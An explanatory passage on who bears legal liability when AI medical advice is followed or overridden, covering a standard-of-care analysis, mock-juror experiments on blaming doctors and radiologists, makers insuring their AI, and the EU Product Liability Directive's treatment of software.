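When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, a court usually asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is what a competent colleague would have done. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this test to AI advice under American law. The table shows the cases in which the patient is harmed.

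| The AI recommended | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrongly for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Standard care, rightly | Overrode it | Yes |
| Unusual care, wrongly | Followed it | Yes |
| Unusual care, rightly | Overrode it | No |

On this analysis, liability depends only on the care the patient received, whatever the AI advised. The legally safest course for a doctor is therefore to ignore any unusual recommendation, even when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Price and colleagues expected this to change if using AI became part of the standard of care.

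In a 2021 experiment on how jurors might judge doctors who use AI, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to assess a doctor whose patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care had no similar effect.

In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it.

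If real juries react the same way, a professional who wrongly overrides an AI runs a greater legal risk than one who makes the same mistake in agreement with it. That gives reviewers a reason to follow advice they doubt. Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less likely to blame the radiologist. A hospital that keeps such figures can therefore protect its staff as well as its patients.

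When an AI acts alone, there may be no professional to sue. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because no one has brought them such a case. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI, and the makers of IDx-DR accepted liability for their system's results. Accepting liability is easier for a product with one narrow task than for a general model that a hospital has adapted.

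European law will soon make it easier to bring claims against software makers. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a patient harmed by an AI's wrong prescription, but not someone whose loan application was wrongly refused by a bank's AI.
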